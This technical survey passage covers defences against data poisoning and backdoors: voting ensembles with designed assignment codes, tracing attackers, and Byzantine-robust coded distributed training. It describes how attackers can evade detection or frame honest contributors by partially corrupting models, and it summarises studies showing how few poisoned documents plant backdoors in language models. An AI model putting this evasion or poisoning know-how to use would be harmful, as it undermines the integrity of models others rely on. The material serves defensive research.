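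None of these attacks used a hidden trigger, and a test based on validation performance would probably miss a backdoor. Votes do reveal a backdoor, but only once someone submits an input containing the trigger. The two methods therefore detect different attacks, although a server could use the same groups with a better test.

Some later methods have similar aims but don't use a designed code. *SMTFL* (2025) scores contributors in groups of three by how much the group's combined update improves or harms the shared model. All three members get the same score, so an honest contributor can get a low score because of others in its group. The server can reduce this problem by placing the three in different groups in later rounds, which amounts to adaptive group testing. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) tests each contributor's model on synthetic data and looks for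 outliers. This avoids having to decode group results, but the server has to see the individual models that secure aggregation is meant to hide.

### Keeping the clean models

Once the defender knows who the attackers are, the matrix shows which models never trained on their data and can stay in service without retraining. In the eight-contributor example, contributors 1 and 4 are malicious, so the defender can keep models 5, 6 and 7 and retrain the other five without those two contributors' data. A single shared model would have to be retrained, because it was trained on everyone's data.

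The defender keeps more models after identifying attackers if each model trains on data from fewer contributors. If each model of the two-attacker code trains on data from exactly four of the 16 contributors, 55% of the models remain after the defender identifies two attackers. With 11 contributors per model, only 31% remain on average after the defender identifies one.

If every vote fits the assumptions, the clean models are the ones that voted for the true label, so the defender can find them without knowing who the attackers are. Knowing who they are helps when the votes are noisy, because a model trained on an attacker's data may still classify one triggered image correctly. The defender can then use the assignment matrix to see that the model is unsafe to keep.

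Correctly identifying the malicious contributors matters most for retraining. When contributors 5 and 6 attack the seven-contributor code and the decoder wrongly identifies contributor 4 as malicious, the defender still keeps the right model, since model 4 is the only clean one. But the retrained models would then exclude an honest contributor's data and include both attackers' data again. Attackers could deliberately cause this mistake by corrupting only some of the models trained on their data.

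## Which guarantees remain when attackers break the code's assumptions?

If attackers corrupt only some of the models they reach, a detection code still guarantees that a unanimous vote is right. Recovering the true label from a split vote requires a stronger code, in which no 2k contributors together reach every model. The tracking guarantee weakens most, because attackers who control which exposed models fail can avoid identification and, with some codes, cast suspicion on innocent contributors.

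### Partial corruption

In the three-model code, the decoder outputs the wrong label if an attacker corrupts only one of the two models exposed to it. For example, given a stop sign, the decoder picks the lone "speed limit" vote, while a majority vote would still be right.

This can happen by accident. Suppose each of the two exposed models independently picks up the backdoor with probability s. The decoder fails if exactly one model picks it up, which has probability 2s(1 − s). A majority vote fails if both do, which has probability s². The decoder is better only if s is above two thirds. At s = 0.99, the decoder fails 2% of the time and the majority vote fails 98% of the time. At s = 0.5, the decoder fails 50% of the time and the majority vote fails 25% of the time.

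An attacker who can influence which models fail can defeat the code without relying on chance, and larger codes are more fragile. In the six-model code for two attackers, suppose contributor 1 corrupts only model 1, which is trained on data from contributors 1 and 2. The lookup table attributes the other five votes to an attack by contributors 3 and 4, so the decoder returns the attacker's label and wrongly identifies two innocent contributors as malicious. In the 462-model code from the lock puzzle, a single corrupted vote against 461 has the same effect.

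The probabilistic decoder can resist this, depending on its settings. Qiao and colleagues tested it with a prior attack probability of 50% and a success rate of 99%. With those settings, the lone "speed limit" vote in the three-model code gets 78% of the weight, assuming a single attacker, two equally common labels and clean models that are right 90% of the time. With a prior below about 20%, the decoder follows the majority, but then it is wrong whenever an attacker corrupts both exposed models. No setting handles both attacks, because both produce a two-to-one split.

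A decoder that relies on the pattern of wrong votes can fail when that pattern is incomplete, but a guarantee against arbitrary corruption does not depend on the pattern.

### Evidence on independence

Language models provide good evidence that a lone attacker's backdoor takes hold in every exposed model, as independence requires. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, an October 2025 study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough, although they made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. Fine-tuning gave similar results, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how often the attack succeeded.

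If a lone attacker submits its data only once, every model trained on that data gets the same number of poisoned documents, so the backdoor should usually work in all of those models or in none.

With several attackers, however, a model exposed to only one of them may get too little poison, because 100 poisoned documents were not enough in the same study. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?*, measured how the number of attackers affects attacks on federated image classifiers. Adding attackers raised the success rate in every run, by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average, depending on the setting. A trigger can also be split among several attackers, each of whom trains the model on one piece.

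Near the threshold, the outcome can depend on chance. In a test on software agents in *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026), four training runs that differed only in random seed produced backdoors with success rates from 23% to 99.7%.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (November 2026) provide the most direct evidence against independence. In *Homeopathic Learning*, they found that poisoned examples can have little effect alone but create a backdoor once clean data is added. In one experiment, they trained a small network on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the false label 7, together with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When they put the patch on new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network classified 9.8% of them as sevens. This rose to 60.5% after they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch to the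 training data.

Their explanation is that the patch and the digits 0 to 4 always occur together in the first training set, so the network can attribute the label 7 to the digits. The clean images show that these digits without the patch are not sevens, so the network attributes the label to the patch instead. They saw the same effect in a language model trained on number lists written by a model that had been instructed to answer in German. When trained on 5,000 such lists, all from prompts containing the name Michael, the new model never answered in German. When 100,000 ordinary lists were added, it answered in German for 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael. Training for longer on the poisoned lists alone had no such effect.

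The independence assumption rules out backdoors whose success depends on which honest contributors' data a model includes. Such a backdoor may work in a model trained on everyone's data because some honest contributor supplies the contrast it needs, and fail in a model that leaves that contributor out. If contributors hold similar data, every exposed model probably has enough contrast in its training data. The risk is greater when their data differ, which is also when high data utilisation is most valuable.

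The effect of poisoning can also vary in strength. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports an attack that planted text in public discussions to make language models favour one of two named entities. In the smallest model, the preference rose by 3.0 points when 0.001% of the training text was poisoned and by 18.6 points at 0.1%. After instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the two largest kept less than 15%. This attack had no trigger, but a backdoor of intermediate strength would work on only some inputs, and models exposed to it could easily disagree.

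### The 2k condition

Some protection remains however the exposed models behave. If clean models are always right, a unanimous vote in a detection code is also right, because at least one of the models is clean. A defender who answers only when all the models agree is therefore safe from arbitrary corruption, though attackers can then make the system refuse to answer.

To recover the label from a split vote, the defender needs a matrix in which no 2k contributors together reach every model:

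$$s(A)\neq(1,1,\ldots,1)\quad\text{for every set }A\text{ of at most }2k\text{ contributors.}$$

This is the definition of a detection code, with 2k in place of k. Likewise, an ordinary error-correcting code that can detect any 2k errors can correct any k.

The decoder searches for a set B of at most k contributors such that all models trained without data from B predict the same label. It then returns that label.

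The decoder always gives the right answer if the condition holds. A suitable set exists, because removing the real attackers, A, leaves only clean models, which all vote for the true label. The decoder may find a different set, B, first. But A and B together contain at most 2k contributors, so at least one model trains on data from neither set. That model is clean, so it votes for the true label. It also remains after B is removed, and since the remaining models agree, they all vote for the true label.

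No decoder can do without the condition. Suppose some 2k contributors reach every model, and divide them into two sets of k, A and B. Let every model that A reaches vote "speed limit" and all the others vote "stop". There are two explanations:

- The sign is a stop sign and A attacked. The clean models are those that A does not reach, and they all vote "stop".
- The sign is a speed-limit sign and B attacked. The clean models are those that B does not reach. A reaches all of them, so they all vote "speed limit".

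Both explanations fit every vote. In the second, B may have left some of its exposed models alone, which arbitrary corruption allows.

### One attacker among four contributors

The six-model code, with one model for each pair of four contributors, satisfies the condition for one attacker. Any two contributors supply data to every model except the one trained on the other two's data.

Suppose contributor 1 attacks a stop sign and corrupts all three models it reaches, which ties the vote. The decoder tries each contributor in turn:

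| Contributor removed | Remaining models, by training pair | Their votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 3, 2 and 4, 3 and 4 | stop, stop, stop |
| 2 | 1 and 3, 1 and 4, 3 and 4 | speed limit, speed limit, stop |
| 3 | 1 and 2, 1 and 4, 2 and 4 | speed limit, speed limit, stop |
| 4 | 1 and 2, 1 and 3, 2 and 3 | speed limit, speed limit, stop |

Only the removal of contributor 1 leaves a unanimous vote, so the sign is a stop sign.

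Now suppose contributor 1 corrupts only the model it shares with contributor 2, the case that misled the lookup table. Removing either contributor 1 or 2 leaves three votes for "stop", while removing 3 or 4 leaves a split, so the decoder returns "stop". The same matrix can therefore protect against two attackers who corrupt everything they reach, or against one attacker who may do anything, depending on which decoder the defender chooses.

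If the clean models are perfect, arbitrary corruption also halves the number of attackers tolerated by the two designed codes for 12 contributors that Qiao and colleagues tested. The six-model code tolerates one attacker instead of two, and the 15-model code tolerates two instead of four.

### The price of the stronger guarantee

At least one model has to leave out any given 2k contributors, so each model can train on at most n − 2k. The data utilisation ratio can therefore reach

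$$\frac rn=1-\frac{2k}{n},$$

compared with 1 − k/n under full corruption. With 20 contributors and two attackers, the limit is 80% instead of 90%. A majority vote allows only 25%, even with a model for every subset. If half of the contributors are malicious, the limit falls to zero and no assignment works.

Reaching the limit requires one model for every set of n − 2k contributors, or 4,845 models in this example. A defender who accepts lower utilisation can instead use a covering design for 2k attackers. The table shows the minimum number of models when each trains on half of the contributors and the number of contributors suits the design.

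| Attackers | Full corruption | Arbitrary corruption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 30 |
| 3 | 14 | 126 |
| 5 | 62 | 2,046 |

The 2,046 models protect against ten attackers under full corruption but only five under arbitrary corruption. To protect against ten under arbitrary corruption, the defender would need more than two million models.

### Allowing for honest mistakes

The decoder can also tolerate mistakes by clean models. If up to e of them may be wrong on the same input, any 2k contributors must leave at least 2e + 1 models unreached. The decoder looks for a set of at most k contributors whose removal leaves at most e votes against some label, and returns that label.

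The true label always qualifies, because removing the real attackers leaves at most e mistaken votes. Suppose another label also qualifies after removing some set B of contributors. At least 2e + 1 models train on data from neither the attackers nor B. At most e of these models vote against the true label, and at most e vote against the other label. So at least one model would have to vote for both labels, which is impossible.

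With only 2e unreached models, the votes can have two explanations. Half of those models could vote for each label, and the remaining votes could split as in the earlier argument, so each explanation requires only e honest mistakes.

The decoder's advantage over a majority vote can be large. Suppose one of eight contributors is an attacker, and the defender trains a model on each of the 70 possible sets of four contributors. The attacker's data goes into 35 of these models, so the attacker can force a tie in a majority vote even if every clean model is right. But for any two contributors, 15 models use data from neither, so the decoder still finds the true label even if seven clean models are wrong.

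A defender could satisfy the condition more easily by training several copies of each model on the same data. This would help little in practice, because image classifiers tend to err on the same images. The guarantee holds only if the number of mistakes on one input stays within a limit, and a difficult image can easily cause more mistakes than that.

### False accusations

Once the defender knows the true label, it knows which models voted wrongly. These are all the models the attackers contribute to under full corruption, but may be any subset of them under arbitrary corruption. If only one model is wrong, any of its contributors could be responsible, so no matrix can identify the attacker unless that model has a single contributor.

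More wrong votes do not necessarily help the defender identify the attackers. Suppose there are two attackers, and the models that vote wrongly are exactly those trained on data from at least two of contributors 1, 2 and 3. Any two of the three could be the attackers, because each wrong model uses data from at least one member of every pair. Each of the three is innocent under one of these explanations, so the defender cannot be sure that any particular contributor is guilty.

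High utilisation makes this problem worse. If each model trains on data from a share ρ of many contributors and the assignment is balanced, about $3\rho^2-2\rho^3$ of the models train on data from at least two of any given three contributors. That is about 16% of the models at a utilisation of 25%, 50% at 50% and 90% at 80%. At 80% utilisation, nine tenths of the votes could be wrong and the three contributors would still be equally plausible suspects.

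### What fingerprinting codes promise

Distributors of films and software face a similar problem. They can trace a pirated copy to its buyer by hiding a different pattern of marks, called a fingerprint, in each copy. Boneh and Shaw (1998), in *Collusion secure fingerprinting for digital data*, studied buyers who compare their copies and alter the marks that differ to hide their identities.

Staddon, Stinson and Wei (2000), in *Combinatorial properties of frameproof and traceability codes*, distinguish codes that trace at least one member of a coalition from weaker ones that only prevent framing. *Improved Constructions of Frameproof Codes* (2012) describes several types:

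- With a secure frameproof code, a coalition of at most k buyers cannot frame another coalition of at most k that has no members in common with it.
- With an identifiable-parent code, every copy the coalition can make is traceable to at least one member.
- A traceability code also allows the distributor to find a member quickly.

None of them promises to name the whole coalition, since a member whose copy contributed nothing leaves no evidence.

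When these codes are applied to an ensemble, contributors correspond to buyers and models to places in the film. A contributor's mark at a model is 1 if the model trains on that contributor's data and 0 otherwise, and a wrong vote is a 1 in the pirated copy. Fingerprinting relies on the marking assumption, which is that pirates who all have the same mark at some place must reproduce it (Laarhoven, 2014, *Asymptotics of Fingerprinting and Group Testing*). In an ensemble, this holds when every attacker has a 0 at a model, because the model is clean and they cannot corrupt it, but it can fail when they all have a 1, because they can still let the model vote correctly.

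Full corruption is what Laarhoven calls the all-1 attack, in which the pirates output a 1 wherever they can. He points out that group testing assumes a known rule of this kind and so involves no malicious adversary. When the distributor does not know what the pirates will do, the required fingerprint length for k pirates among a large number n of users rises from about $k\log_2 n$ to about $2k^2\ln n$, which is roughly 14 times as long for ten pirates. These figures allow a small chance of error and rely on the full marking assumption, so they do not apply directly to an ensemble.

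### What carries over

Protection against framing still holds if the matrix is disjunct, because every honest contributor then has a clean model. If clean models are always right, the defender can safely accuse anyone whose models all voted wrongly. But any attacker can escape this rule by leaving one of its models alone. In the six-model code, when contributor 1 corrupts only one model, the rule accuses nobody, because every contributor has at least one model that voted correctly.

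Reliable tracing is not guaranteed in general once attackers break the code's assumptions. The thesis *Wide-Sense Fingerprinting Codes and Honeycomb Arrays* uses an idea of Boneh and Shaw to show that only trivial identifiable-parent and traceability codes exist when pirates have enough freedom to alter the marks. The example with three suspects shows a similar obstacle for ensembles.

Tracing is possible if the attackers have to corrupt enough models. *Bounds on Traceability Schemes* (Gu and Miao, 2016) studies encrypted broadcasts in which every subscriber receives w keys. Traitors can build a pirate decoding device from a mixture of their keys, but the device needs w keys to work. In a traceability scheme for k traitors, the subscriber who shares the most keys with the device is always a traitor.

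The following ensemble has the same property for two attackers. The defender places 16 contributors in a four-by-four grid and trains a model on each row and each column. The defender then uses a finite geometry to split the contributors into four groups of four in three more ways, and trains a model on each group. Across all five splits, any two contributors share exactly one group. The ensemble has 20 models, each trained on data from 25% of the contributors, and each contributor supplies data to five models.

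Two attackers reach only nine of the 20 models, so a majority vote remains correct if the other 11 are right. If at least five models vote wrong, one attacker must reach at least three of any five of them. An innocent contributor shares only one model with each attacker, so it reaches at most two. The contributor who reaches the most of those five is therefore guilty. With only four wrong votes, an innocent contributor and both attackers may each reach two, so the rule can fail.

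The same reasoning works for k attackers if each contributor reaches w models, any two contributors share fewer than w/k² models, and at least w votes are wrong. In a balanced design, two contributors share on average a fraction (r − 1)/(n − 1) of the models each one reaches, so this method limits utilisation to about 1/k². With 100 contributors, each model could train on data from at most 25 of them if there are two attackers, and from only one if there are ten.

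Such a design also gives extra protection against framing. Gu and Miao proved that if a scheme traces k traitors in this way, even k² traitors cannot assemble all of an innocent subscriber's keys. In the example, four attackers can reach at most four of an innocent contributor's five models.

However, attackers need not corrupt w models. A pirate device with too few keys is useless, but attackers who backdoor only a few models may go unidentified. The rule identifies attackers reliably only when they corrupt enough models, which still helps a defender decide whom to exclude after a serious attack.

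### Who counts toward k?

Under full corruption, attackers count together toward k only if they share a trigger. If contributors 1, 3 and 5 in the three-model code plant backdoors with different triggers, the decoder can treat each trigger as an attack by one contributor, even though every model contains two backdoors.

Clarke and colleagues provide some evidence that separate backdoors can coexist. They trained a language model that learned five at once, each linking a different name to a different language. But the groups can be counted separately only if each backdoor stays dormant without its own trigger and no input contains triggers from several groups. If one image contains all three triggers, every model in the example may fail. A guarantee against arbitrary corruption must hold without these assumptions, so its k must include all malicious contributors, whether or not they cooperate.

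One party may also control many contributors. Lian, Zeng and Wang mention fleets of hacked devices, colluding organisations and fake accounts (Sybil identities). Each account can count toward k. Under arbitrary corruption, a party that can register as many accounts as there are honest contributors defeats every assignment.

However, accounts with identical columns count only once. Suppose one hospital holds three accounts in the six-model code for 12 contributors in four groups of three. The accounts reach all six models if they are in different groups, but only three, the same as a single account, if the defender puts them in one group. A defender should therefore group accounts that the same party might control, such as those from one organisation. This works only if the defender can recognise the connection.

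For text from the public web, it may be hard to decide who counts as a contributor. If the defender treats each website as one contributor, a single person who posts on many discussion sites can poison the data of many contributors without controlling any of the sites. *Computational Propaganda* relied on posts of this kind, so the number of malicious people may be a poor guide to k.

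## What changes when the voters themselves are corrupted?

Giving machines overlapping data spreads the damage when the data are malicious, but it protects the vote when the data are sound and some machines report false results. A false report affects only one vote, however much data the machine received, and honest machines agree more often when they see more of the data. Ruling out any effect from b corrupted machines requires processing every part of the data at least 2b + 1 times. Assignments with less repetition protect many votes, but not all.

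### One row instead of one column

In distributed training, a server splits the data into parts and sends them to n machines called workers, up to b of which are corrupted. Each worker computes a gradient, which shows how to change the model's parameters to reduce its error. The server combines the gradients, updates a shared model and repeats the process. The workers therefore vote at every training step, whereas the ensembles in earlier sections vote only when they classify an input.

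In *Election Coding for Distributed Learning*, Sohn, Han and colleagues (2019) study a version in which each worker reports only the sign of the gradient, one bit per parameter. The server takes a majority vote on each parameter and moves it a small fixed step in the winning direction.

Their allocation matrix G has one row for each worker and one column for each part of the data, like the code matrix H. A malicious contributor corrupts a column of H, so each additional 1 in that column gives the contributor another vote. A corrupted worker affects only one row of G, and therefore one vote, however many 1s the row contains.

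Suppose five workers process one part of the data each, and three parts give a plus and two a minus. The vote is three to two, so one corrupted worker can reverse it. If every worker processed all five parts, the honest workers would all report a plus, and even two corrupted workers could not outvote them, but this would take five times as much computation. Election Coding looks for assignments that need less computation and still protect close votes.

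Sohn and colleagues compare the method to an election in which someone may tamper with a polling station's result. The parts of the data are the voters, and the workers are the polling stations. Each voter votes at several stations, and each station sends only its winner's name to the central office.

### When can b false votes change nothing?

Each worker reports the more common sign among its own parts, and the server takes the majority of the reports. Sohn and colleagues assume n is odd and give each worker an odd number of parts, so there are no ties. They want the result to always match the majority sign among the n parts, whatever the b corrupted workers report.

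The hardest case is the closest possible split, in which (n − 1)/2 parts dissent from the majority. For a set M of dissenting parts, let w(M) be the number of workers that have more of their parts inside M than outside it. Even if they are honest, these workers report the wrong sign. The assignment tolerates b corrupted workers if and only if

$$w(M)\le\frac{n-1}{2}-b\quad\text{for every set }M\text{ of }\frac{n-1}{2}\text{ parts.}$$

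If the condition holds, b false votes bring the number of wrong votes to at most (n − 1)/2, which is still a minority. If it fails for some M, the attacker can corrupt b workers that would have voted correctly and reverse the result. With one part per worker, w(M) is always (n − 1)/2, so the condition fails even for b = 1.

### Five workers, one of them corrupted

For n = 5 and b = 1, the condition allows any two dissenting parts to mislead at most one worker. Sohn and colleagues give this assignment:

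$$G=\begin{array}{l|ccccc}&\text{part 1}&\text{part 2}&\text{part 3}&\text{part 4}&\text{part 5}\\\hline\text{worker 1}&1&0&0&0&0\\\text{worker 2}&0&1&1&1&0\\\text{worker 3}&1&1&1&1&1\\\text{worker 4}&1&1&1&1&1\\\text{worker 5}&1&1&1&1&1\end{array}$$

The workers process 19 parts in total, an average load of 3.8. Workers 3, 4 and 5 see everything, so they are always right if they are honest. There are ten possible pairs of dissenting parts:

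| Dissenting parts | Number of pairs | Misled workers | Honest vote | After one false vote, at worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part 1 and any other | 4 | Worker 1 | 4 to 1 | 3 to 2 |
| Two of parts 2, 3 and 4 | 3 | Worker 2 | 4 to 1 | 3 to 2 |
| Part 5 and one of parts 2, 3 and 4 | 3 | None | 5 to 0 | 4 to 1 |

The correct sign wins every time. Workers 1 and 2 are never both misled, because that would take three dissenting parts, namely part 1 and two of parts 2, 3 and 4. For five workers with odd loads, no assignment that works needs less computation, because any other choice of loads either needs more or lets two dissenting parts mislead two workers.

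For larger n, the construction again gives some workers a single part, others 2b + 1 parts and the rest all the parts. With 15 workers, two of them corrupted, five workers process one part each, two process five each and eight process all 15, for an average load of nine parts per worker.

The guarantee does not cover poisoned data. If the five parts would split three to two with clean data, a malicious contributor who supplies one of them can reverse the majority before any worker reports it. The majority of the parts also does not always match the sign of the true gradient, because each part is only a sample.

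### Random assignments

In a version that requires less computation, each worker includes each part at random with a fixed probability. Sohn and colleagues illustrate the framework with another five-worker matrix, which shows the effect of a light load. Its workers process part 1; part 2; parts 1, 3 and 5; parts 2, 4 and 5; and parts 1, 3 and 4, an average load of 2.2. The result withstands a false vote for four of the ten possible pairs of dissenting parts, compared with none if each worker processed only one part. But if parts 1 and 3 dissent, they mislead three honest workers and the vote is wrong even without an attack, because part 1 reaches three workers and has too much influence.

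Sohn and colleagues proved that the probability of a wrong sign shrinks to zero as the number of workers $n$ grows, if the corrupted workers are a minority and the average load grows roughly as $\sqrt{n\log n}$. In their numerical example, with a fifth of the workers corrupted, the error probability per parameter is below 1% for 40 or more workers. But by their formula, each of 40 workers would have to process about 24 parts. The experiments used average loads of only two or three, and the bound gives no guarantee at those loads.

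The random assignments still worked well in those experiments, which trained an 11-million-parameter network on CIFAR-10, a small task by 2026 standards. The corrupted workers reversed every sign they reported. The table shows how many minutes training took to reach two levels of accuracy.

| Workers | Corrupted | Assignment | Average load | Minutes to 79% | Minutes to 88% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
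| 5 | 2 | Uncoded | 1 | Never | Never |
| 5 | 2 | Random | 2.5 | 56 | 245 |
| 5 | 2 | Fixed, designed for one corrupted worker | 3.8 | 59 | 245 |
| 9 | 3 | Uncoded | 1 | 750 | Never |
| 9 | 3 | Random | 2 | 352 | 609 |
| 9 | 3 | Random | 3 | 123 | 394 |

Overlap increased the computation in each step, but training needed fewer steps. The advantage was smaller when fewer workers were corrupted. With two of nine workers corrupted, the uncoded vote took 382 minutes to reach 89% accuracy, while a random assignment with an average load of two took 334 minutes.

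The fixed code helped against two corrupted workers even though it guarantees protection against only one. Guaranteeing protection against two out of five would require every worker to process all the data, because the three honest workers would always have to be right to outvote the two corrupted ones.

An attacker who knew the overall majority could vote against it every time, and so do more damage than a worker that reverses its own sign. The reversed vote is correct whenever the worker's own parts were misleading, which happens often with a light load.

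### Recovering the exact gradient

*DRACO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) sets a stricter goal. The server recovers the exact sum of all the gradients, so the final model is identical to one trained without an attack. Any convergence proof for the training method therefore still applies.

They proved that this takes an average load of at least 2b + 1. Suppose only 2b workers process some part. If half of them report results based on a false gradient for that part, b workers support each of two values, and the server cannot tell which value is correct. The same argument applies to a majority vote on signs when that part decides the result. As with the 2k condition for contributors, no 2b workers may hold every copy of a part.

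A simple repetition code achieves the minimum. With 15 workers and two corrupted, the server forms three groups of five workers and gives each group five parts. All five members of a group compute the sum of the same five gradients. At least three members are honest, so the most common answer in each group is correct, and the server adds these three answers. Honest workers must return exactly the same numbers, or the server must treat nearly equal answers as the same.

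DRACO's average load is 5 in this example, compared with 9 for the fixed version of Election Coding. But Election Coding needs less communication, because its workers send one bit per parameter rather than a full number, which is typically 32 bits. As a compromise, the workers in DRACO's groups could report how many of their five parts have a positive sign for each parameter. This count is between 0 and 5, so it fits in three bits, and the server can still recover the exact majority with a load of 5.

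Servers that don't rely on redundant computation usually take some kind of median of the gradients. The workers do no extra computation, but finding the median can take longer than computing the gradients. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, DRACO was several times to orders of magnitude faster than methods based on the geometric median. But DRACO needs much more computation when many workers are corrupted. To tolerate seven corrupted workers out of 15, every worker would have to process all the data.

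### Placing the copies

If each part has fewer than 2b + 1 copies, an attacker may control some of the results, but placing the copies well keeps the number of corrupted results small. *DETOX* (Rajput, Charles and colleagues, 2019) uses a small amount of redundancy to filter out most false gradients, then applies a robust method such as a median to the rest. Its guarantees assume that the corrupted workers are chosen at random. *ByzShield* (Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy, 2020) considers an attacker who knows the whole assignment and corrupts the most damaging set of workers.

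Suppose 15 workers process 25 parts, with three copies of each part and five parts per worker. The server takes a majority vote among the three copies, so an attacker controls a part by corrupting two of the workers that hold it. If the server divides the workers into five groups of three and gives everyone in a group the same five parts, two corrupted workers in the same group control all five, or 20% of the total.

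Latin squares spread the copies better. A Latin square of size five is a five-by-five grid in which each of five symbols appears once in every row and column. The 25 cells represent the parts, and each worker receives the five cells that contain a particular symbol. Three such squares provide assignments for 15 workers. The squares are mutually orthogonal, which means that any symbol from one square and any symbol from another coincide in exactly one cell. Two workers therefore share at most one part, so an attacker who corrupts both controls at most one of the 25 parts.

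| Corrupted workers | Parts controlled, groups of three | Parts controlled, Latin squares |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 4% |
| 3 | 20% | 12% |
| 4 | 40% | 20% |
| 5 | 40% | 32% |

The attacker generally wants its workers to hold copies of the same parts, because two corrupted copies outvote an honest one. Overlap between attackers therefore hurts the defender here, although it helps the defender against malicious contributors. To limit the overlap, the defender should make any small set of workers cover many different parts. Graph theorists call an assignment with this property an expander. Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy derive a limit on the attacker's control from the eigenvalues of the assignment matrix, which measure how well the assignment expands.

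After the votes, the server takes a median across the 25 parts to limit the influence of those the attacker controls. In simulations, this kind of placement reduced the share of corrupted gradients by more than 36% on average compared with earlier methods. On CIFAR-10, it had an average accuracy advantage of 20% under the most sophisticated attacks. Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy describe DRACO as a defence against randomly chosen workers, but its guarantee covers any b workers, including ones that cooperate and know the defence. DRACO's weakness is the amount of computation it requires.

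### Finding the corrupted workers

Coded computing can tolerate more false results than copying does, because each worker receives a mixture of all the data. The server draws a polynomial curve through the blocks of data and gives each worker a different point on it. If the workers apply a polynomial function to their points, the correct results lie on another polynomial curve. Once there are more results than it takes to determine that curve, the server can look for those that do not fit. If t correct results determine the curve and n workers respond, the server can locate up to

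$$\left\lfloor\frac{n-t}{2}\right\rfloor$$

corrupted workers.

For example, suppose 21 workers apply a quadratic function to three blocks of data. The curve through three blocks has degree 2, and the function doubles this to 4, so five correct results determine the answer. The server can therefore locate up to eight corrupted workers. If it instead gave each block to seven workers and took majority votes, it could tolerate at most three corrupted workers in the same group. The server can also mix in random noise so that small groups of workers learn little about the data. Protecting against three colluding workers raises the number of correct results needed to 11, so the server can locate only up to five corrupted workers.

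These limits hold only for exact arithmetic. Computers round numbers, so honest results also miss the curve slightly, and the server may identify the wrong worker as corrupted. A worker usually returns many numbers, each belonging to a different curve, and a corrupted worker is in the same position on all of them. *Robust Analog Lagrange Coded Computing* (2025) therefore reduces misidentifications by searching all the curves together. This improved accuracy most when the number of corrupted workers was at the limit of what the code can correct.

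Which point each worker receives also matters. Borah, Harshan and Sharma (2026), in *Balancing Privacy and Robustness in Coded Computing Under Profiled Workers*, consider a server that already suspects 12 of its 21 workers. Corrupted workers are easiest to locate if the suspects' points are spread out along the curve. But placing almost all of those points towards one end is best for privacy, because colluding workers there learn less about the data. A greedy search finds compromises between privacy and ease of location. The method relies on every corrupted worker being among the suspects.

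Most neural networks are not polynomials, so the server has to approximate either the network or the curve. *Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable Approximate Distributed Coded Computing* (Martínez-Luaña, Gude-Santos and colleagues, 2026) approximates the curve and uses group testing to find and remove corrupted workers. A group fails its test if the answer reconstructed from its results differs too much from the expected one. When some workers added noise to their results on MNIST, accuracy stayed above 96%, compared with about 63% without protection. The experiments do not show how often the server removed the right workers.

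### Attackers who want their answers accepted

None of these codes can guarantee a correct answer once corrupted workers outnumber honest ones. The server can only reject conflicting reports, so the attacker can stop it from getting any answer. *Game of Coding* (Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali, 2024) argues that many attackers would not want to do so. On blockchain platforms that pay for accepted computations, a rejected report earns nothing and cannot distort the result. The attacker therefore prefers an error that is large but still small enough for the server to accept.

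In the basic model, one honest and one corrupted worker each report a number. The honest report differs from the true value by at most Δ because of rounding or approximation. The server accepts the reports if they are no more than ηΔ apart and uses their midpoint as its estimate. Two honest reports can be 2Δ apart, so η = 2 is the strictest sensible rule. The server announces η first, and the attacker then chooses the error that best serves its goal.

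A more lenient rule can benefit the server. Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali (2026), in a tutorial also titled *Game of Coding*, give an example with Δ = 1. Under the stricter rule, η = 2, the server accepts 37% of the time and has an average squared error of 2.10, which corresponds to a typical error of about 1.4. Under the more lenient rule, η = 6.75, it accepts 81% of the time, but the typical error rises to about 3.2. The lenient rule is better if the server places enough value on getting an answer, as it does in this example.

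Fake accounts do not help the attacker in this game. The server uses only the highest and lowest reports, so extra reports between them change nothing. If the attacker supplied both extremes, the honest report would lie between them, closer to the midpoint, and the error would tend to be smaller.

These results depend on what the attacker wants, much as the correction codes depend on full corruption. If the attacker cares little about acceptance, the server can end up never accepting anything, as in another of the tutorial's examples. The server also needs to know the attacker's preferences or learn them over many rounds, and an attacker who plans ahead might mislead it while it learns. Even adding honest workers can leave the server worse off, because the attacker changes its strategy in response. So far the theory covers only workers that all compute the same number, and extending it to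 more efficient codes remains an open problem.
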